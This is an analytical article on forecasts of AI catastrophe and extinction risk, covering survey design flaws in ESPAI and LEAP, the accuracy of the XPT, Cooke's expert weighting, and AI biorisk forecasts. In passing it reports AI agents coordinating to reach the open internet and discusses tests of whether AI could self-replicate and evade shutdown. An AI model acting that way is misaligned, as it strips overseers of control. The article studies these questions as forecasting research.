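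Grace also argues that if 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% and 50% mean. Many ESPAI respondents gave such figures, and she finds it implausible that they were all trying to express minuscule risks. She is probably right about them, but the median could still be tiny. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general extinction question answered 10% or more. If they all meant it, and everyone who gave a lower figure meant something tiny, the median would be tiny because the second group is a slight majority. As Grace would reply, it would be odd if almost nobody really believed the risk was near 5%, so her argument makes a tiny median unlikely without ruling it out. The finding that a large minority sees a sizeable risk is better supported.

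Grace also expects that, if the lower numbers were people's considered views, researchers who had thought more about AI would give answers closer to them. Instead, those who had thought about its social impacts "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. This is useful evidence, but people who are already worried may choose to think more about AI. Thinking about AI is also different from practising with very small probabilities.

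Finally, she knew of only one study that had found the effect, and she points out that even a second would not show which format gives better answers. Sandkühler and colleagues accept that their respondents might show a similar effect, although they suggest that quantitative training may reduce it. The existing evidence comes from the public, so it cannot justify dividing researchers' answers by several hundred thousand, but it is a good reason to run the same experiment on researchers.

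### What counts as disempowerment?

ESPAI's extinction question also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts added this phrase to include futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. Grace lists the resulting ambiguity among the survey's main limitations, because nobody knows how much of the reported probability is for literal extinction. She thinks the share for extinction may be small, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments.

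A researcher might give a 1% chance to everyone dying and a 15% chance to AI systems permanently taking over all important decisions while people live comfortably. She could answer 1% or 16%, depending on whether she thinks comfortable powerlessness is "similarly severe". The wording also leaves unclear whether a small group that used AI to rule everyone else would have disempowered "the human species" or only most of its members. A headline that shortens the answer to "risk of extinction" gives only one reading, which may not be the one respondents had in mind.

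Respondents gave higher probabilities on average when the question named a narrower cause. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than AI causing one in any way. Yet the median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general version, and the mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%.

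Zvi suggests that this may be the conjunction fallacy, in which a more detailed story seems more probable because it is easier to imagine. He also notes that the medians make the difference look larger than it is, since the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. With 1,321 answers to one version and 661 to the other, a gap of four points could be due to chance.

The difference in means between the general version and ESPAI's other question on the subject is harder to dismiss. In the other question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes and gave "extremely bad" an average of 9%, although that category is, if anything, broader than the outcome in the general version. People may assign a lower probability to disaster when they have to divide 100% among good, neutral and bad futures than when they are asked about disaster alone.

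### How LEAP mistook votes for probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had a different problem, because panelists were asked for one quantity and the report described another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the panel's first three rounds. One question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant but does not transform society.

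The panellists had to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The report and the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally presented these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves, such as a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

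Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. Suppose Ann is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario. Ben also expects 30%, but he is only 51% sure, and he thinks the share is as likely to be higher as lower if he is wrong. Both should answer 30%, despite their different levels of confidence. Neither has said how likely slow progress is. Ann might be almost certain that progress will be slow and still expect most of her colleagues to choose a different scenario.

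The same distinction applies to elections. If a model expects a candidate to win 55% of a two-way vote, the candidate's chance of winning depends on how far off the forecast typically is. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, victory is almost certain if the typical error is one point, and the chance is about 69% if it is ten. In their work on voters' forecasts, Barnfield et al. point out that converting vote shares into probabilities requires knowing how much the estimates vary. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) found that voters judged the closeness of a race differently when they saw a probability of winning than when they saw a projected vote share.

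LEAP's vote shares would equal probabilities if panellists expected the whole panel to agree and be correct. For example, a panellist who gives rapid progress a 51% chance would then see a 51% chance that everyone chooses "rapid" and a 49% chance that no one does, which makes the average share 51%. That average is the best answer because LEAP scores this question by squared error. Once panellists can disagree or make mistakes, the vote share may not match the probability.

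In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal works through several examples of this. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% would imply that she saw only a 4% chance of rapid progress. If she instead expected nobody to choose "rapid" by mistake, the same answer would imply about 26%.

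Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what respondents had to predict. At least one panellist, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread it. Some people probably gave their own estimate of the chance of rapid progress while others predicted the vote, and an average of these two kinds of answer has no clear meaning.

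Asking about the panel's vote made sense because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the vote provides an outcome for scoring the forecasts. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, gave the example of a stubborn panellist, Bob, who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say separates his own opinion from his forecast of theirs, and researchers can reward him for accuracy. Economists and psychologists sometimes ask people about others for a similar reason, to encourage honest answers.

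This is a reason to ask the question this way, but it doesn't make the answer a probability of rapid progress. As titotal points out, one panellist may give 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, and another because he thinks the panel will vote at random. In titotal's view, the institute should have asked directly for the probability of each scenario, then added questions about the panel's vote that it could score.

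Bouchard also objected that the original text left out the words "best matching". A world that best matches the rapid scenario need not contain everything the scenario describes. One author quickly accepted this point but at first defended reporting the shares as probabilities. By early December the institute had changed both the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

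Bouchard also thought even the slow scenario assumed too much progress, including household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have led them to treat it as a minimum. The author who replied said "best matching" covered worlds with even less progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The correction changed how the report described the answers but not the scenarios themselves, so this part of the dispute remained open.

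Karger argued that the error had little effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. He has a point, since the finding that experts expect less of AI than AI company leaders do also draws on other questions, such as one in which the median expert predicted 2% growth in white-collar employment by 2030. But only a handful of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and the announcement twice used the 23% figure, an obvious number for a journalist to quote.

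### What better survey design can repair

Asking random groups different versions of a question shows how much the wording matters, but it can't reveal a bias that all the versions share. ESPAI's three extinction questions all ask for a percentage, so their similar results don't rule out the "1 in X" problem. AI Impacts could test for it by asking a random half of its respondents to answer in that format, and by showing the example probabilities to only some respondents. ESPAI has also preserved a mistake in its wording to keep its waves comparable, asking about HLMI within 40 years where its other questions say 50.

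Pilot interviews help more when people misunderstand a question than when they understand it but have no stable opinion to report. An interview like the ones AI Impacts conducts before launching a survey might well have caught a LEAP panellist giving a probability when the question asked for a share of votes. Experts misread simpler questions too. In the 2023 wave of its survey, AI Impacts discarded 555 answers from 206 people who had said that a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

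Publishing a questionnaire lets outsiders find mistakes the researchers missed. Bouchard could compare LEAP's misleading sentence, on page 32 of the report, with the exact question on page 104. AI Impacts has also published all its questions, along with anonymised data. However, a correction may not reach every copy of a claim. The page with the corrected LEAP announcement still had an automatically generated summary that included the claim that experts "assign only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress.

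## Have the experts' forecasts been accurate?

The best test so far of the experts' accuracy comes from the XPT. Its organisers asked the same people about the near future and the end of the century, and the outcomes of some near-term questions are now known.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (A summary by Rose Hadshar with the Forecasting Research Institute swaps the two totals, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, so the expert figures on AI come from a small group.

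Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an AI catastrophe was three pages long.

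The organisers could not pay forecasters today for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, earning more the closer those predictions were to the answers given. Persuasive explanations could also win prizes. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones.

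The table shows each group's median probability for two outcomes. Catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
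| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction from AI is eight times as high. The two groups gave almost the same answer, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so Karger doubts that the experts exaggerate every small probability. The groups were also fairly close on when advanced AI would arrive (2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters), but much further apart on its effects. The experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

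Participants hardly changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

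The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and replies that often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another thought comment threads were the wrong medium for such complicated arguments and had wanted to set up calls. A third commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

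### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the forecasts on these questions, which covered AI, weapons and climate technology. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field did almost equally well. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), a gap small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores matched those of a participant at about the 3rd percentile.

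Experts and superforecasters nearly tied overall, but the experts came closer on AI and were further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists may tend to expect too much of the technology they study, which may have happened to help them on AI, but two climate questions are too few to establish this.

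Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules. But these rules can't replace forecasters on extinction risk. There is no trend in AI-caused extinctions to extend, and a rule that predicts no change would give extinction a probability of zero every year and appear accurate until an extinction happened.

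The median of many forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. Medians may have slightly outperformed a rule that always predicts no change, though the evidence is weak, and they did not outperform trend extrapolation. Taking the median couldn't correct the forecasts on AI because nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, about 3.7 times as high. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should now be about 79% confident that the experts are.

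The experts did better than the superforecasters on this question, but their forecast was still poor. Their median forecast has a Brier score of 0.84 (lower is better), compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters' and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with an 8.6% chance, the experts' median forecast, should happen about one time in twelve. But AI systems also did better than most participants expected on three tests of language models, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, and the superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

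Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. This greatly overstates the evidence because it treats the questions as independent. All four depended on how fast AI would improve, so underestimating that pace could by itself have caused every miss.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement about catastrophe, so the experts could be right about progress and still be wrong about catastrophe. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative) would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times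 the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

The institute also checked whether the most accurate participants were more or less worried than the rest. It divided participants into four groups by their scores on the resolved questions and compared the groups' long-run forecasts. Accuracy had almost no correlation with any of the long-run risk estimates. Short-range skill may have little to do with judging the next 75 years, or the 38 questions, many of them about things that barely changed, may have been too weak a test to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Either way, nobody can use the scores to identify the participants whose extinction estimates deserve the most trust.

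### LEAP's estimates and early record

LEAP is larger than the XPT, and its panellists answer new questions every few weeks. When Murphy and colleagues described it in November 2025, it had 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists gave the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For LEAP's 2030 scenarios, they had given predicted vote shares instead.

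The Greek news site insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median for 2100 under two assumptions about AI in 2030. The median is 2% if AI remains only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks. The assumed speed of progress therefore affects the estimate more than the choice between experts and superforecasters, whose overall medians for 2100 differ by a factor of about two.

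In the XPT in 2022, the experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' figure has barely changed since then, while the experts' has fallen from 12% to 5%. LEAP recruited a different and much larger group of experts, so the fall doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried. The XPT's experts had unusually strong ties to the effective altruism movement, and 42% of them had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 has risen from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though only about half as much time remained for a catastrophe to happen.

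If 2030 passes safely, the result would favour the superforecasters over the experts by only about 1.002 to 1, because the superforecasters gave that outcome 99.9% and the experts gave it 99.7%. Someone who began evenly split between the two groups would end up 50.05% confident in the superforecasters. It would take about 660 independent results this weak to equal the evidence from the olympiad. Even a safe passage to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. A safe 2030 would therefore not prove people worried about AI risk wrong, at least those who gave probabilities like these.

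Forecasts of less extreme events will be better tests of accuracy. In the ninth wave, respondents also estimated the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters expect serious accidents and attacks, but doubt that these will grow into something that kills hundreds of millions.

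LEAP is too new to have much of a record, but the early signs resemble the XPT's misses on AI. In the eighth wave, which opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected METR's measure of software-task length to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That result already exceeded the public's forecast and accounted for 1.6 of the 1.9 hours of growth that the median expert had expected over more than eight months. The question stays open until the end of the year, but the experts' forecast will be accurate only if progress nearly stops.

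Panellists have also revised their expectations upwards. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between the two groups. Most people moved by less than a point, and a revision doesn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong.

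Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do on some questions. *Introducing LEAP* reported in November 2025 that the two groups rarely differed, and that when they did, the experts tended to expect more progress. By the following spring, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. The olympiad result is therefore a less useful guide to the present, because the superforecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 may have learned from their mistake.

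Some future scores will also depend on technicalities. The median panellist gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Why more debate did not close the gap

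If the XPT's participants failed to agree because they barely engaged with each other, a smaller and more intensive exercise should have produced more agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 domain experts who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median worried participant spent 31.

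At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

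The organisers chose people for their disagreement, so these figures don't describe experts or superforecasters in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants. This makes the 20% useless as an estimate of what AI experts think, but it hardly affects the study's aim of finding out what the two sides disagreed about.

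The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explained little of their disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. The organisers looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds, and concentrated on ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

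The effect was so small because the sceptics thought such a finding unlikely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that they gave it about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If the finding never comes, a sceptic's estimate should fall only to about 0.09%, since a 1% chance of rising to 1% accounts for a hundredth of a percentage point of her current 0.1%. In the summer of 2026, METR described how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. That is the kind of evidence the sceptics said they wanted, though it is not a finding that AI can replicate itself and evade shutdown.

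Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the medians were 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics). But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups were also close on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population through misaligned AI and very low human well-being. The worried group gave these a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%.

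The disagreement over dates reflected different ways of reasoning. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be very hard. The worried participants started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be just as dangerous to us. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. No forecasting question for 2030 is likely to settle which way of reasoning works better, though both sides said they would be influenced if people they respected changed their views.

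### Experts or superforecasters?

Superforecasters owe their reputation to the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the average of a control group by 60%. One commenter in the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* concludes that everyone should move towards the superforecasters' view, because earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found domain experts much worse at prediction.

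That record doesn't transfer easily to AI risk. The control group consisted of untrained forecasters working alone, so the 60% isn't a comparison with experts. The questions were about events such as changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe, and dramatic political events usually don't happen within the year or so that such questions cover. People can do well on them by doubting that anything dramatic will happen, but that habit may mislead forecasters about a technology that is changing quickly. On the XPT's near-term questions, where superforecasters and experts did compete, the superforecasters' advantage disappeared.

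The reciprocal scores seem to offer better support, though it is limited. The XPT participants who best predicted other people's answers were also less worried about AI. The five AI experts with the highest scores had a median forecast of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but five people is a very small sample. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other.

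The case for trusting the experts is that they know the subject and their forecasts were closer on all four AI benchmarks. But those who took part may not be typical experts. Few would spend months debating existential risk with strangers unless they already found the topic compelling, and half of those who started dropped out. One commenter on the tournament suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The lower expert median in LEAP is consistent with this, though its panel also differs in other ways.

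Each side can accuse the other of believing what suits it. An AI researcher may enjoy thinking that her field will decide the fate of humanity, but a writer in the forum discussion points out that she may equally prefer to think of herself as developing wonderful technology. Since wishful thinking could account for either view, it explains very little. Another commenter observed that some forecasters with strong recent results, including the group Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that he had noticed only a handful of cases and might have been looking for them.

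The experts have the better record on how fast AI will advance, but LEAP suggests that the superforecasters have caught up. Neither group has a record on whether advanced AI will kill a large part of humanity. Three months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. LEAP's medians of 2.4% and 5% by 2100 are therefore better read as two informed opinions than as a more and a less accurate forecast. They probably represent informed opinion more fairly than the XPT's 12% or the worried group's 20%, because LEAP's experts are more numerous and less concentrated in one movement.

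More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

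## Can a small expert panel estimate a specific AI risk?

In forecasting tournaments, many people predict broad outcomes. A company deciding whether to release a model, or an official deciding which safeguards to require, often needs to answer a narrower question, such as how much AI will increase the damage from ransomware. Few people know enough to answer such a question, so structured elicitation uses a small panel of experts and a careful procedure.

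### How a panel produces a number

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports a panel's views on ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. A panel that size can work if its members know different parts of the problem. However, the team describes its panel as a convenience sample, so it may not cover the main schools of thought.

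The organisers then split the expected annual loss into four factors that are multiplied together: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does. They also divided the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving between machines. An expert who can't estimate what AI-assisted ransomware will cost next year may still know how often intruders get past the first stage. For each part, the experts received an estimate of its value without AI, based on past attacks, and said how AI would change it.

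The team also had to define "AI", so it chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimated each quantity by assuming that attackers had a system able to solve a certain task and everything easier. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of ability and gave written reasons for all 50 estimates.

Organisers often train a panel before it starts, using practice questions that show people how often the truth falls outside their ranges. The wording of the questions can also help. Under the IDEA protocol, experts give four numbers for each estimate: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adopts this four-step format because it reduces overconfidence.

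The nine experts made their first estimates alone, discussed each other's numbers and reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then revised their estimates alone. A traditional Delphi study would have kept them anonymous so that a famous expert couldn't sway the group, but people discover more quickly in conversation that they have understood a question differently.

Either method takes a lot of work. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. A study of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years.

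### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert equal weight in the final figure. Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to those who do better on *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For example, a ransomware panel might have to estimate the average ransom in a set of unpublished police records.

For each question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The first row below shows where a perfectly calibrated expert would expect the true answers to ten seed questions to fall. The other rows show invented results for two experts, Maria and Tom.

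| | Below low value | Low value to median | Median to high value | Above high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Maria | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Tom | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Tom is overconfident, because four of the ten answers fell outside his ranges when only about one should have. To measure this, the analyst takes the share of answers that fell in each column (*s*) and the share expected there (*p*), computes *s* × ln(*s*/*p*), and adds up the results, counting an empty column as zero. Maria's total is 0.075 and Tom's is 0.311. The analyst multiplies each total by twice the number of questions, which gives 1.5 for Maria and 6.2 for Tom, and looks these up in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The table gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This probability is the calibration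 score, so higher is better. Maria gets 0.68 and Tom gets 0.10.

Maria could have got a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also scores informativeness. Suppose every question has a scale from 0 to 100, and Maria's typical answer is 20, 50 and 80, while Tom's is 35, 50 and 65. The analyst compares these answers with those of someone who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly over the scale. The informativeness score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the scale that each interval covers. Maria's intervals cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the scale, so her score is 0.23. Tom's ranges are narrower, and his score is 0.79.

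Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, 0.16 for Maria and 0.08 for Tom, so she gets about two-thirds of the weight and he gets a third. If Maria sees a 5% chance that AI-assisted ransomware will cost small businesses more than $1 billion next year, and Tom sees a 20% chance, the panel's combined estimate is 10%. With equal weights, it would be 12.5%. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight.

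Ten questions are few for this purpose. If just one of the correct answers that fell below Tom's range had been slightly higher and fallen inside it, his calibration score would have been 0.31. He would have received just over 60% of the weight, and the panel's estimate would have been 14%.

### Do the weights improve the answer?

Weights will look good if analysts test them on the same seed questions they used to set them. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies by setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. The weighted panels scored higher than the equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness. They scored higher because their ranges were much narrower, while their calibration was somewhat worse. A user who mainly fears being surprised by an extreme event might reasonably prefer equal weights.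 More tests by people who did not invent the method would be useful.

The weights may also matter little in practice. A 2019 study used Cooke's procedure with 22 specialists to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. When Lorenz and Fritz pooled the usable answers with equal weights, they got a median of 120 mm for 2050 under high warming, about the same as the published performance-weighted median.

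A more basic objection is that no seed question resembles an unprecedented AI event. An analyst can check whether Tom knows last year's ransoms, but not whether he can judge what criminals would do with a system far better than any they have had. Supporters of the method can reply that seed questions mainly test whether people know the limits of their knowledge, and that someone who gives too narrow a range for ransoms is unlikely to be more careful about less familiar questions. I expect this is true for small steps beyond present experience. For large steps it is an assumption, which an experiment in biology partly tests.

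### Biological risk

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts about AI and epidemics from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

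The median expert put it at 0.3%. The experts then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached certain abilities by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median rose to 1.5% in that scenario, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts also thought safeguards would remove most of the added danger. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies kept their best models closed and protected them against *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This comparison is probably more useful to policymakers than either number, because the same people made both estimates and many of their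 errors should affect both alike.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3, available in April 2025, apparently already matched them when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test. The 0.3% baseline partly reflected the belief that such performance was years away. Anyone who gave both medians must have put the chance of AI reaching that level by early 2026 at 20% or less, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

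Later forecasters did not put the risk at 1.5%, even though the condition for that estimate had been met. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists that began after August 2025. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. They were different people from the earlier panel, and they may have been counting on safeguards. Still, a conditional estimate is a poor guide to what experts will believe once the condition is met.

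The survey's main purpose was to predict the results of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus, half with the internet alone and half with language models as well. Some of the models had their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

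The experts therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Superforecasters came closest to the trial's results, predicting a success rate of 8% without AI and 16% with it, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The virologists' medians implied that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. Most of the virologists' error therefore came from overestimating how often beginners would succeed without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard their work is for beginners.

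After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A larger fall would have been hard to justify, because the models dated from mid-2025 and only about nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, too few to rule out that AI had doubled the success rate. The forecasters said that if a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median would rise to 0.7%.

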